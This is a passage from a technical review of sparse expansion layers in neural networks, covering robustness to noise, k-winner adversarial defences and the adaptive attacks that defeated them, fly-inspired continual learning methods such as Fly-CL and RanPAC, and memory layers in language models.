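| 200 | 40 | 20 | about 1 in 900,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 200 | 100 | 50 | 56% |

Widening the layer steeply reduces false matches if the code is sparse, even when k grows in proportion to the width m. Widening hardly helps if half the units are active, because two such codes share half of their active units on average at any width. Ahmad and Scheinkman found the same pattern in simulations with 24 active units and a threshold of 12. Codes with graded values behaved similarly if both codes had values on about the same scale. If one code has much larger values, a single shared unit can be enough for a match.

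The formula assumes that every code is equally likely, which is rarely true of real inputs. If only 50 of the 200 units ever became active, the chance of a false match in the four-unit example would be 2.8% instead of 0.18%. The formula also doesn't account for how many of an input's active units stay active in a noisy copy, which depends on the weights. With random weights, a coding level of 0.05 and a cluster size of 0.2 at the input, about half of them stay active, so many copies would fall below the threshold.

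### The layer

Ahmad and Scheinkman designed a layer to produce such codes inside an ordinary network. Each unit connects to a random subset of the units below it. Training adjusts the weights of these connections but never adds new ones. A k-winner rule then selects the active units, which keep their values.

A few units could win for most inputs and leave the others unused, so the layer also includes boosting, which favours units that have rarely been active. Let a_j be the recent share of inputs for which unit j was among the winners. Before the ranking, the layer multiplies the unit's drive by

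exp[β (k/m − a_j)],

where β sets the strength of the boosting. With k/m = 0.1 and β = 1.5, the factor is 1.16 for a unit that never wins and 0.55 for one that wins half the time. The inactive unit can therefore beat the busy one with less than half its drive. Boosting affects only the choice of winners, which then pass on their original drives. It does a similar job to the adaptive thresholds in Krüppel and Tetzlaff's network.

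The test networks had one or two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image, followed by a hidden layer and a linear readout. In the sparse networks, the k-winner rule replaced ReLU in the convolutional and hidden layers. Only the hidden layer had sparse weights, because sparse weights made no difference in the small filters. After training, Ahmad and Scheinkman raised k by 50%, which slightly improved accuracy.

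### Corrupted digits and noisy speech

Ahmad and Scheinkman set a random share of the pixels in each MNIST test image to a value near white. They used 11 noise levels, from 0 to 50% of the pixels in steps of 5%, and added up the correct answers over all levels. With 10,000 test images, the highest possible score is 110,000. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Network | Hidden layer | Accuracy without noise | Correct out of 110,000 |
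|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, one convolutional layer | 1,000 units | 99.14% | 74,569 |
| Dense, two convolutional layers | 1,000 units | 99.31% | 97,040 |
| Sparse, one convolutional layer | 150 units, 50 active | 98.41% | 100,306 |
| Sparse, two convolutional layers | 700 units, 100 active | 99.09% | 103,764 |

The best sparse network made about half as many errors as the best dense one (6,236 against 12,960). The difference is large compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was 2,853 for the dense network and 1,125 for the sparse one. Both sparse networks were slightly less accurate than their dense counterparts on clean images, so accuracy without noise was a poor guide to robustness.

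The speech test used one-second recordings of spoken digits from zero to nine. Ahmad and Scheinkman mixed each recording with white noise, at levels from 0 to 50% of the mixture. Summed over the noise levels, the dense network gave 8,730 correct answers and the sparse network 11,233, about 29% more. On clean recordings, their accuracies were nearly the same, at 96.4% and 96.7%. Dropout, a common way to make networks more robust by silencing random units during training, lowered the dense network's total to 7,681.

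The k-winner rule may have helped partly because white pixels can raise the drives of many units at once. Under ReLU, more units then become active, but under the k-winner rule, a rise shared by all units does not change which units win. Ahmad and Scheinkman did not test this explanation. They also tried only one kind of noise on each dataset, so it is unclear how far the gains carry over to other kinds, such as dark pixels or blur.

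### Which kind of sparsity helped

Ahmad and Scheinkman also trained MNIST networks that mixed dense and sparse parts. All of those in the table have two convolutional layers.

| Convolutional layers | Hidden activity | Hidden weights | Correct out of 110,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | Dense | 97,040 |
| Dense | Sparse | Sparse | 100,318 |
| Sparse | Dense | Dense | 102,328 |
| Sparse | Sparse | Dense | 100,322 |
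| Sparse | Dense | Sparse | 70,566 |
| Sparse | Sparse | Sparse | 103,764 |

A single sparse hidden layer on top of dense convolutional layers recovered about half of the gain. Sparse convolutional layers with a dense hidden layer recovered nearly 80% of it.

Sparse weights raised the score by about 3,400 when the hidden activity was sparse, but lowered it by almost 32,000 when the activity was dense. The network with sparse weights and dense hidden activity was the worst of all, even though its convolutional layers were sparse. Ahmad and Scheinkman give its share of nonzero weights as 0.3% in one place and 30% in another, so it is unclear how sparse the weights were. At 0.3%, each hidden unit would have had only a handful of inputs.

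These experiments test sparsity better than they test expansion. On MNIST, the sparse hidden layers had 150 or 700 units, compared with 1,000 in the dense networks, and the sparse network with 150 units outscored both dense ones. The hidden layer in the speech network compressed its input from about 1,600 values to 1,000 units.

One sparse speech network had a wider hidden layer than the dense network, with 1,500 units instead of 1,000. It had 100 active units, like the ordinary sparse network, and only 10% of its possible connections. It scored 10,752, slightly below the ordinary sparse network's 11,233, though the gap is within the variation between runs. On MNIST, the best sparse network had 64 filters in its second convolutional layer, while the dense one had 30. The dense and ordinary sparse speech networks both had 64, so the number of filters cannot explain the gain on speech.

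### Sparse connections without sparse activity

Sparse weights with dense activity do not give poor results in all networks. In *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers that have only some of the possible connections at any time. During training, the method regularly removes the weakest connections and adds new ones elsewhere. The activity stays as dense as in an ordinary network.

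On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, a network with half of its connections beat the dense network on 18 of 19 types of image corruption. On the larger ImageNet photographs, removing 10% of the connections raised accuracy under the strongest pixel noise by up to a quarter relative to the dense network. Wu and colleagues found the largest gains for noise that varies quickly from pixel to pixel. They suggest that sparse training makes the network rely less on fine detail. The gains came at moderate sparsity, and training could change which units were connected, unlike in Ahmad and Scheinkman's layer.

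Sparse connections have also helped agents that learn from rewards, although there is less evidence for this. In *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Graesser, Evci and colleagues (2022) trained networks to play Atari games, then added Gaussian noise to the pixels with a standard deviation of up to 30 on a 0–255 scale. They compared sparse and dense networks that had the same number of weights and played about equally well without noise.

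With 10% of the standard number of weights, the sparse networks trained with the best method resisted strong noise better than the dense ones in all three games shown. With 50%, the dense network was the most robust in Q*bert, but sparse networks did better in Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. Differences were small when the noise was weak. Graesser and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

In this comparison, the sparse networks kept the standard layer width while the dense ones had narrower layers, so at 10% of the weights the sparse layers were roughly three times as wide as the dense ones. The granule-layer calculation with a fixed number of connections also favoured many units with few inputs each. But smaller networks were generally more robust to strong noise in these games, so width alone is unlikely to explain the benefit.

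### An agent modelled on the cerebellum

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CDRL*, tested a network that combines a large expansion, sparse connections and sparse activity. Their agent learned a version of Pong from screen images. Three convolutional layers feed a layer of model granule cells, with about 27 times as many cells as inputs. Each granule cell has five inputs, and only a small share of the cells are active. The sparse network has about 6 million parameters, compared with about 13 million for the dense comparison network of the same depth.

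The full agent also had a module, based on the dendrites of Purkinje cells, that slowly adjusts the strength of each granule cell's signal according to recent activity. Zhang and colleagues trained the agent both with and without this module, which helps separate its effect from that of the sparse expansion.

Noise was added only after training, either as Gaussian noise on the image (observation noise) or by replacing some of the agent's chosen moves with random ones (action noise). The table shows the share of games won when 5% of the moves were random, averaged over five training runs.

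| Observation noise | Dense network | Sparse expansion only | Sparse expansion and dendritic module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 97% | 98% |
| 1 | 83% | 92% | 96% |
| 2 | 54% | 64% | 81% |
| 3 | 48% | 51% | 70% |
| 5 | 33% | 31% | 54% |

The sparse expansion alone raised the win rate by 4 to 10 points at low and moderate noise, but this advantage disappeared at high noise. Most of the full agent's gain at noise levels 2 and above came from the dendritic module. Win rates varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 23 to 30 points in most entries at noise levels 2 and 3, so even some of the larger gaps are uncertain.

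Zhang and colleagues then varied one feature of the sparse network at a time:

- **Expansion.** Every width they tried beat the dense network. A layer of 16,384 granule cells was more robust than the standard one at medium noise, but not at low or high noise.
- **Connection sparsity.** Giving each cell few inputs made little difference at low observation noise and helped at high noise.
- **Activation sparsity.** The standard network did better than one without the top-k rule, and about as well as the best versions with somewhat denser activity.

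Neither kind of sparsity had much effect under action noise. This makes sense because a random move replaces the agent's choice after the network has processed the image, so a better code cannot undo it.

This is the most direct test of the three features together, but it covers only one simple game and one learning method. Zhang and colleagues describe the activity rule as top-k, but their layer equation multiplies the activity by a random mask, so it is not entirely clear which rule they used. The single-feature comparisons also seem to use the network with the dendritic module, which may have changed how much each feature mattered.

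Wang (2026), in *Joint Training Across Multiple Activation Sparsity Regimes*, applied a top-k limit across the hidden layers of an image classifier and repeatedly changed k during training. Two versions of the method were more accurate than dense training on small photographs not seen in training. Each result comes from a single run, and the results do not measure robustness to noise.

### k-winner layers as a defence against attacks

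The tests so far used random noise. To find an adversarial perturbation, an attacker usually computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which a small change raises the error fastest. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, then repeats both steps while keeping the total change within a limit.

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) proposed the k-winner rule in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* to make gradients useless for adversarial attacks. They replaced ReLU with the rule throughout standard image classifiers, without widening the layers.

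The k-winner rule makes the network's output discontinuous. A ReLU unit's output rises gradually from zero, but a unit that enters the winning set immediately passes on its full drive, and the unit it displaces drops from about the same value to zero. The two units have different output weights, so the input to the next layer jumps. Sparser codes give larger jumps because the weakest winner has a larger drive. If the drives are Gaussian, the weakest winner is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean when a tenth of the units are active and 2.33 when a hundredth are.

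Xiao and colleagues also proved that these jumps are close together in a wide layer with random Gaussian weights. Let β be the squared length of the change to the input, counting only the part perpendicular to the input itself, divided by the input's squared length. In the notation used here, any change of at least this size almost certainly alters the set of winners if the width m is at least of the order of

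(d / fβ) × log(d / fβ).

If the logarithm is ignored, quadrupling the width halves the length of the change that is guaranteed to alter the winners. Sharma and Navlakha give the complementary guarantee that a small enough change leaves the winners the same. A defence based on jumps benefits from the instability of a wide layer.

Training still works because it adjusts the weights, not the input. A small change to the weights alters the winners for only a few training examples, and the resulting jumps have a negligible effect on the total error over all examples.

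#### The claimed robustness and the stronger attack

Xiao and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 and let the attacker change each colour value by about 3% of its range. They trained some networks normally and others with adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data. The k-winner networks did better under all attacks that used their gradients.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then attacked the networks that Xiao and colleagues had released. The table lists accuracies for networks with a tenth of their units active and for the ReLU versions.

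| Network | Accuracy without attack | Worst result in the original tests | Result of Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, normal training | 92.9% | 0.0% | – |
| k-winner, normal training | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% | – |
| k-winner, adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

The k-winner rule did not protect the normally trained network, and with it, adversarial training gave almost none of the protection it gives a ReLU network. Adversarial training needs an attack that reliably finds input changes that cause errors. If the network's gradients are a poor guide to these changes, the network trains on weak examples and stays vulnerable to stronger ones.

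#### Why the networks looked robust

Tramèr and colleagues first ran the standard gradient attack for 400 steps, where the original tests had used 20 to 40. The error fluctuated strongly, and the attack seemed to succeed only by chance. They then plotted the network's output along a random direction around a clean image. Even for changes of less than 0.1%, the output jumped repeatedly and stayed roughly constant between jumps.

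A small example shows why the jumps in a k-winner network's output defeat a gradient attack. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and the attacker can change a single number x. The margin starts at 1 and rises with a slope of 5 as x grows, except that it drops by 0.02 each time x grows by 0.001, because a new unit becomes active. The net change is −0.015 per 0.001, so the margin reaches zero at x ≈ 0.067. But the gradient is 5 everywhere between the drops, so an attacker who follows it to lower the margin would decrease x, which is the wrong direction. Comparing the margins at x = 0 and x = 0.01 gives the true average slope of −15.

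The final attack by Tramèr and colleagues also averaged over a region. At each step, it estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 random perturbations about as large as the allowed change. After 100 steps, the network misclassified nearly every image. The k-winner rule had hidden the direction of the damaging changes without removing them.

This problem, called gradient masking, was already well known. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence needs testing against an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence. Xiao and colleagues knew of this work but argued that their defence was different because an attacker would have to replace the k-winner rule with a smooth approximation in every layer, and the errors would build up. An attacker can avoid this approximation by averaging over random perturbations.

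Xiao and colleagues also tried transfer attacks, which create adversarial images on a separate network and then apply them to the defended one. The normally trained k-winner network kept 62.6% accuracy under such an attack. Gradient attacks lowered its accuracy further, which they took as a sign that the network was not simply masking its gradients. But transfer attacks are often weak, because two networks can represent the same images quite differently. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) makes a similar criticism and adds that the original tests did not consider an attacker who can query the network and has its training data.

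This does not contradict the results of Ahmad and Scheinkman, who used random noise. But their layer has the same jumps, so its robustness to white pixels is not evidence that it would withstand an attack. Tramèr and colleagues even suspected that the jagged output could create errors near images that a ReLU network classifies correctly. This fits the earlier finding that a random sparse expansion amplifies the weakest noise by the largest factor.

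### Sparse layers without jumps

Masked gradients still make defences look stronger than they are. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examined an unrelated defence and found an error surface so "spiky" that simple gradient attacks were unlikely to succeed. Two existing tests would have given strong evidence of the problem.

*Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) avoids jumps in output by using soft thresholding, which sets small values to zero and moves the others towards zero by a fixed amount, so a unit that becomes active starts from zero. The computed gradients agreed with slopes measured by making small changes to the input, and the agreement did not get worse in deeper networks. The networks also stayed robust when the attack left the thresholding step out of its gradient calculation, which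 can get around masked gradients.

A mathematical guarantee removes the dependence on any particular attack. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) derives one for a linear projection W followed by a linear readout with weights u. If an attacker can change every input by at most ε, the output can move by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of Wᵀu. The decision is therefore safe as long as

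ε < margin / (sum of the absolute values of Wᵀu).

With a margin of 2 and a sum of 50, no change of less than 0.04 per input can alter the decision. Sparse projection weights tend to make the sum smaller. In experiments with a small nonlinear network after the projection, where the exact guarantee no longer applies, accuracy still fell more slowly under strong attacks with sparse weights than with dense ones. This benefit comes from connection sparsity, as in Harris's analysis of corrupted inputs. The projection is a form of principal component analysis, which usually compresses the input.

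There is also some evidence that wide layers with sparse activity make language models harder to attack. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted sparse layers, typically 16 times as wide as their input, into language models. Attacks then succeeded less often, even when the attacker could compute gradients through the added layer.

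## Sparse expansions against forgetting

A neural network usually trains on examples in random order. If the examples arrive one task at a time, the network tends to lose the ability to do earlier tasks as it learns later ones, because training changes weights that the earlier tasks depend on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they call the attempt to avoid it continual learning. A sparse expansion should help because each example changes only the weights that leave its active units, so two inputs that share few active units use mostly different weights.

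### How much forgetting overlap causes

Training a linear readout on a new input can change an output it already gets right for an old, unrelated input, because the two inputs may share active units. If the update raises the output for the new input by 1 and is spread evenly over its k active units, each of their weights changes by 1/k. The output for the old input then changes by the number of shared active units divided by k, which on average equals f, the fraction of units that are active. This is 5% of the update when 100 of 2,000 units are active, and 50% when half are active.

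If later updates have random signs, they partly cancel, and at f = 0.05 the interference matches the original signal only after about 340 new inputs. But when tasks arrive one at a time, the updates often push in a single direction. While a classifier learns to recognise cats, for example, each cat image may lower its output for "dog", and no dog images arrive to raise it again. The interference then matches the signal after only 20 full-sized updates, or after two if half of the units are active. Sparseness therefore delays forgetting but does not prevent it, and forgetting also depends on the learning rule.

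### A rule that only adds

Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha (2021), in *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies*, proposed a learning rule based on the mushroom body. The expansion uses the same kind of sparse random connections as the fly hash. The winners keep their activity, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each class has one output unit. When an example of class j arrives, the weight from expanded unit i to output unit j becomes

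w_ij + β φ_i,

where φ_i is the unit's activity and β is the learning rate. No other weight changes. The weights cannot exceed 1, and Shen and colleagues set an optional decay term to zero.

In the fly, learning instead weakens the synapses onto the output neuron for the opposite behaviour. With two behaviours, the net effect is the same. With more classes, the fly's rule would have to weaken the synapses onto every other output neuron, which would cause more interference.

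A small example shows why adding is safer than subtracting. Suppose that class A activates units 1, 2 and 3, class B activates units 2, 3 and 4, and all weights start at zero. After one example of A, class A has a weight of 1 from each of its units. If a perceptron is then given B's code, it scores the code 2 for A and 0 for B. To correct this mistake, it adds 1 to B's weights from units 2, 3 and 4 and subtracts 1 from A's weights from the same units. A's own code now scores 1 for A and 2 for B, so the perceptron has forgotten A. Under the fly rule, which skips the subtraction, A's code scores 3 for A and 2 for B, and B's code scores 3 for B and 2 for A.

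The rule can favor classes with more examples. If B had supplied two examples, its weights would be 2 and A's code would score 4 for B. The cap on the weights limits this bias, and some decay would too. Shen and colleagues tested the rule only on balanced classes.

#### The tests

The first dataset, MNIST-20, combines ten handwritten digits with ten types of clothing, split into ten tasks of two classes each. The second, CIFAR-100, has 100 classes of photographs, split into 25 tasks of four. The network saw each example once, and all examples of one class arrived before the next class began. Its inputs were features from a frozen network pretrained on other images. MNIST-20 had 84 features, expanded to 3,200 units, and CIFAR-100 had 512, expanded to 20,000.

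The comparison methods received the same features:

- Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.
- Gradient episodic memory stores some old examples and checks new updates against them.
- Brain-inspired replay generates activity patterns that resemble those of earlier tasks and trains on them again.
- A plain network has no protection.

| Method | Accuracy on MNIST-20 after 10 classes | Average loss of accuracy on a task by the end |
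|---|---|---|
| Fly rule | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Brain-inspired replay | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Gradient episodic memory | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Plain network | 0.19 | nearly 1 |

The plain network scored about what it would get by recognising only the last two of the ten classes. After all 20 classes, the fly rule scored at least 0.19 higher than every other continual method and 0.11 lower than a network trained on all the classes in random order. On CIFAR-100, it led the other continual methods by at least 0.15 and trailed the network trained in random order by 0.13.

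Extra parameters do not explain these results. Apart from the replay method, the comparison networks had layers of the same size but also trained the input weights. On MNIST-20, they trained about 333,000 weights in total, compared with 64,000 for the fly rule. Shen and colleagues did give the fly rule one advantage by setting its coding level to one divided by the final number of classes. At that level, each class could in principle have its own units, but in continual learning the final number of classes may not be available in advance.

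#### Which part of the rule matters

Shen and colleagues also kept the sparse code but replaced the fly rule with logistic regression, which adjusts the weights to every class. Final accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.54 on MNIST-20 and from 0.41 to 0.21 on CIFAR-100. Since the layers were identical, this is good evidence that the fly rule itself reduces forgetting. In a comparison with variants of the perceptron, learning from every example worked better than learning only from mistakes, and lowering the weights of the wrongly predicted class made forgetting worse.

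The evidence for the sparse code is less clear. With a dense code, accuracy on MNIST-20 averaged 0.07, close to the 0.05 expected from guessing. But the dense version left out the winner-take-all step, so apart from the rescaling, the code was also a linear function of the input. A dense nonlinear code might have done better.

### Similar classes

Shen and colleagues proved when the rule can work. Suppose that each class consists of N distinct typical inputs and that no two typical inputs have a cosine similarity above s. With Gaussian input weights, two such inputs share at most about f^(1−s) of their active units. Suppose also that the weights to each output equal the average code of its class, which the rule approximately learns. An input matches itself perfectly, so its average overlap with its own class is at least 1/N. Its average overlap with any other class is at most f^(1−s). The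 rule therefore classifies every typical input correctly if

N < (1/f)^(1−s).

| Coding level f | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The table gives the limit on N. With unrelated inputs, the guarantee covers classes with many typical inputs, but at a similarity of 0.8 and f = 0.05 it covers only classes with one. This bound is worst-case because it assumes that typical inputs within a class share no units, and real classes are usually more favourable. It still shows that the protection weakens quickly as classes become more alike, as the overlap calculations for the granule layer also suggest.

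In the experiments, subtracting weights caused particularly strong forgetting for the digits 3 and 5, which look alike, and less for 3 and 4. The fly rule largely avoided this because the shared units supported both classes about equally, so their effects cancelled out. The published version, *Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting With Associative Learning* (2023), presents the fly rule's advantage over the perceptron as its main theoretical result.

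### A fly module on a pretrained network

The fly's architecture can also be combined with ordinary learning rules. In *Structural features of the fly olfactory circuit mitigate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, Zou, Zang and Ji (2025) placed a sparse expansion between a frozen vision transformer (an image network trained on a large photograph collection) and the readout. The dilemma is that methods protecting old weights also make new tasks harder to learn.

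In the first simulation, the network learned ten odours in five tasks. Raising the coding level made it forget more but learn new odours better, so accuracy peaked at an intermediate level of 1%, below the fly's 5%. The benefit of widening the layer levelled off at an expansion ratio of about 40.

For images, the module had 768 inputs and 30,000 expanded units with 40 inputs each. Only 30 units were active at a time on CIFAR-100 and on CUB-200, which has images of 200 bird species, and 150 were active on VTAB, a mixture of 50 classes from different kinds of images. With plain gradient descent, the module raised accuracy by 22% on CIFAR-100, 25% on CUB-200 and 7% on VTAB. With synaptic intelligence, a method that protects important weights, the gains were 8%, 15% and 5%, and with elastic weight consolidation they were in between. The module also reduced forgetting when Zou and colleagues combined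 it with two methods designed to keep networks able to learn, which did no better than gradient descent on their own.

The comparison networks had no expanded layer. On CIFAR-100, the module's readout has 3 million weights and the plain readout has 76,800, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the fly's design from the effect of having 39 times as many trainable weights. The extra weights need little computation because only 30 units are active per image, so each image changes at most 3,000 weights, fewer than in the plain readout. The expansion itself takes 1.2 million additions per image, much less than the transformer's own computation.

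#### Streaming and unbalanced data

The streaming test trained the network on 100 tasks in a row, each with 10,000 images of digits shown once. Each task either shuffled the pixels in a new way or reassigned the labels. Networks trained with gradient descent, elastic weight consolidation or synaptic intelligence gradually lost their ability to learn, and the module largely prevented this. Methods designed for this problem already had little loss without the module. Accuracy was measured on images as they arrived, so it shows that the network kept learning new tasks, not that it remembered old ones.

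In the unbalanced versions of CIFAR-100, the largest class had 2, 5 or 10 times as many images as the smallest. The large classes came first, last or in random order during training. The module improved accuracy in every case and with all three learning rules, after separate tuning for each scenario.

### Expansion, decorrelation and sparsity

A readout can also avoid forgetting without relying on low overlap. *RanPAC* (McDonnell, Gong and colleagues, 2023) expands the features of a frozen image network to 10,000 units with dense random weights and applies ReLU. About half of the units are active for any image, so the code is not sparse.

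The method keeps two running totals. The matrix C adds up the codes of each class, and the matrix G adds up the products of every pair of units' activities. The readout weights are

(G + λI)⁻¹ C,

where I is the identity matrix and λ limits the size of the weights. This is the standard solution of ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights. Both totals are sums over the examples, so they come out the same whatever order the examples arrive in. For a given λ, the final readout is exactly the one that training on all the data at once would produce.

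Multiplying by the inverse of G also removes correlations. Features from a pretrained network tend to give all classes similar average codes, and the inverse gives less weight to the directions those averages share. McDonnell and colleagues measured the contribution of each step. The table gives the accuracy in per cent after the last task, with the image network left unchanged.

| Dataset | Class averages | With decorrelation | With decorrelation and expansion |
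|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.4 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 61.2 | 67.6 | 71.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.3 | 54.4 | 58.2 |
| CUB-200 | 85.1 | 86.8 | 88.7 |
| OmniBenchmark | 73.1 | 73.1 | 78.2 |
| VTAB | 88.4 | 91.9 | 92.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 37.7 | 62.2 | 66.0 |

Decorrelation added a median of 3.6 points, and the expansion added a further 3.8. The gain from decorrelation was far larger on Stanford Cars (196 car models) but small on the 200 bird species, so decorrelation does not always help much when classes are similar.

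The expansion helped only because of the nonlinearity. Without ReLU, it gave no improvement on ImageNet-R at any width, although the readout had just as many weights. The expansion also requires more storage during training, since G has 100 million entries, or about 400 megabytes as 32-bit numbers.

#### Adding sparsity

In *Fly-CL*, Zou, Zang and colleagues (2025) replaced ReLU with a top-k rule and made the random connections sparse. They kept 10,000 units but used 3,000 active units and 300 inputs per unit, so the coding level is 0.3, six times the fly's. Accuracy here is averaged over all stages of learning, which makes it higher than the final accuracy in the previous table. Times are in seconds per task and exclude feature extraction.

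| Dataset | RanPAC accuracy | Fly-CL accuracy | RanPAC time | Fly-CL time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 94.2% | 93.9% | 84.4 | 5.4 |
| CUB-200 | 92.7% | 93.8% | 33.8 | 0.35 |
| VTAB | 94.2% | 96.5% | 61.4 | 0.34 |

Most of the speedup comes from a faster way of choosing λ. On CUB-200, this cut the time for that step from 7.34 to 0.14 seconds, while sparse connections cut the projection time from 0.22 to 0.08 seconds. RanPAC also takes time to adapt the image network during the first task.

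The gain in accuracy from sparsity appears to be small. Accuracy barely changed over a wide range of k, and it rose as each unit received more inputs. With ResNet-50, an older image network where neither method adapts the features, Fly-CL was 1.2 to 1.9 points more accurate than RanPAC, but that difference also includes the effect of the new way of choosing λ. A readout that corrects for correlations can remove much of the predictable overlap by itself, which may be why sparsity matters so much more for the simple fly rule.

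Width had a larger effect. On CUB-200, accuracy rose from 90.9% with 1,000 units to 93.8% with 10,000. Increasing the width to 20,000 units doubled memory use but raised accuracy only to 93.9%.

Accuracy on old CIFAR-100 tasks still fell by an average of 3.8 points by the end of training. The main cause is probably that the model has to choose among more classes for each old image. Overwritten weights are a less likely cause because the totals keep the statistics of every task. The larger number of classes may also explain part of the 0.07 that the fly rule lost on MNIST-20.

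Zou and colleagues also show that a local synaptic rule converges to the ridge solution. The rule strengthens weights towards the correct output, weakens them according to the readout's prediction, and lets them decay. But the proof averages over all the data. A synapse that followed this rule one task at a time would move towards the solution for the latest task, which is the forgetting that Shen and colleagues found with rules that subtract from the weights. Fly-CL avoids this forgetting by storing totals, and the fly has no known equivalent of G.

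The later *FlyPrompt* (2026) instead uses the expansion to choose which of several small sets of trainable parameters should handle each input, when each example arrives only once and without a task label. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) extends this approach to networks that link images and text.

### Two older designs

Before these methods, Pentti Kanerva described a way to store memories in a sparse expansion, called sparse distributed memory, in 1988. It has many storage locations, each with a binary address. The memory writes an item to every location whose address differs from the item's by at most a fixed number of bits, and later reads from the same locations. The fly rule does almost the same thing, with the class label as the stored content. Zou and colleagues note that Kanerva's memory has no step that removes correlations. Researchers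 returned to the design for continual learning in 2023.

Iyer, Grewal and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Catastrophe*, addressed a problem that an expansion of the input cannot solve. If two tasks require different outputs for the same input, the input produces the same code both times, and no readout of that code can satisfy both. Their network therefore gives each unit a second set of weights, modelled on the dendrites of cortical neurons, which receive a signal s about the current context. The unit's drive is

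(w·x + b) × σ(max_j u_j·s),

where b is a constant, u_j holds the weights of dendritic segment j, and σ squeezes its argument into the range from 0 to 1. A drive of 1 becomes 0.88 if the best segment's response to the context is 2, and 0.12 if it is −2. A k-winner rule then selects the active units, so different contexts can select different winners for the same input.

Iyer and colleagues tested this on simulated robot tasks and on digits with shuffled pixels. The network developed a sparse group of units for each task, and these groups overlapped only partly. Its results were competitive on both problems. The design needs extra weights for every segment and a signal that identifies the context.

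### When the features must also learn

All the random expansions in these experiments use features from a pretrained network. McDonnell and colleagues say that their method relies completely on a good feature extractor and is unlikely to work as well in networks trained from scratch. The Fly-CL results on CUB-200 support this. Changing the image network from ResNet-50 to a vision transformer raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.8%, several times the gain from widening the expansion tenfold.

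RanPAC trains a small number of extra parameters on the first task and then freezes them. This raised final accuracy on Stanford Cars from 66.0% to 77.5% but made no difference on VTAB. On DomainNet, where each task uses a different style of image, it added only 1.9 points, while the expansion added 10.6 points without this first-task training. Adapting to the first task seems to help mainly when that task resembles the later ones.

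Zou, Zang and Ji put trainable layers between the frozen transformer and their expansion module, so the module's inputs changed during learning. Replacing the ordinary readout with the module raised accuracy by 9% to 15% on CIFAR-100 and by 32% to 44% on CUB-200, depending on the learning rule. The module therefore still helped when some of the layers before it were trained, although it again had far more weights than the readout it replaced.

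Larger changes in the features could damage a sparse code more than a dense one. Random expansions amplify small differences in their input, so a modest change in the features could make old images activate many units whose weights never learned their class, even if the readout weights stayed the same. The size of this effect is unknown because no experiment with these random expansions trained the whole image network during the sequence of tasks.

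## Very wide sparse layers in language models

A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a vector of a few thousand numbers called activations, and updates this vector at each layer. The expansions that reduced forgetting in image classifiers had up to 30,000 units. Some layers built for language models have hundreds of thousands or millions of units, of which a few dozen to a few hundred are active for each token.

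Two kinds of layer use both steps of a sparse expansion, the wide matrix multiplication and the top-k rule. Memory layers are part of the model and use the winning units to look up stored information. Top-k sparse autoencoders are separate networks that researchers train on the activations of an already trained model, usually to find out what those activations represent. Both learn their input weights, whereas the fly hash uses random ones.

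### Likeness and influence

Mixture-of-experts layers, which many large language models use, apply sparsity to whole blocks of units instead of single units. A small router network picks one or a few blocks, called experts, for each token, and all the units in those blocks process it. Two tokens therefore share either all of an expert's weights or none of them. The routing also seems to affect what single units represent. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, found that units represented a single feature more often when a smaller share of the experts was active. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that one unit inside an expert often identifies a concept almost as well as many units do, while single units in dense layers do much worse.

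Engram, a module described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), is less closely related to sparse expansion coding. It finds its stored vectors by hashing short sequences of tokens rather than by ranking drives. The paper mentions sparse activity in biological circuits only as a general parallel.

The fly circuit directly inspired the fly hash, BioHash and the fly modules for continual learning, but the layers in language models only resemble it. *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) traces memory layers to memory networks, which are neural networks with a trainable store. Sparse autoencoders come from dictionary learning, which learns basis patterns much as Olshausen and Field's sparse coding does. This gives them a documented link to neuroscience, but to a model of the visual cortex rather than the mushroom body.

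### Memory layers

A memory layer has m slots, each with a learned key and a learned value, and both are vectors. For an input x, the layer first computes a query q, usually with a learned linear map. It then multiplies q by the matrix of keys and keeps the k largest results. The output is a weighted sum of the winners' values,

y = Σ s_i v_i, where s_i = exp(K_i·q) / Σ exp(K_j·q),

and both sums run over the k winners. If k = 2 and the two largest drives are 3 and 2, the winners get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. In the terms of a sparse expansion, the slots are the expanded units, the keys are the input weights, and the values are the readout weights for many outputs at once.

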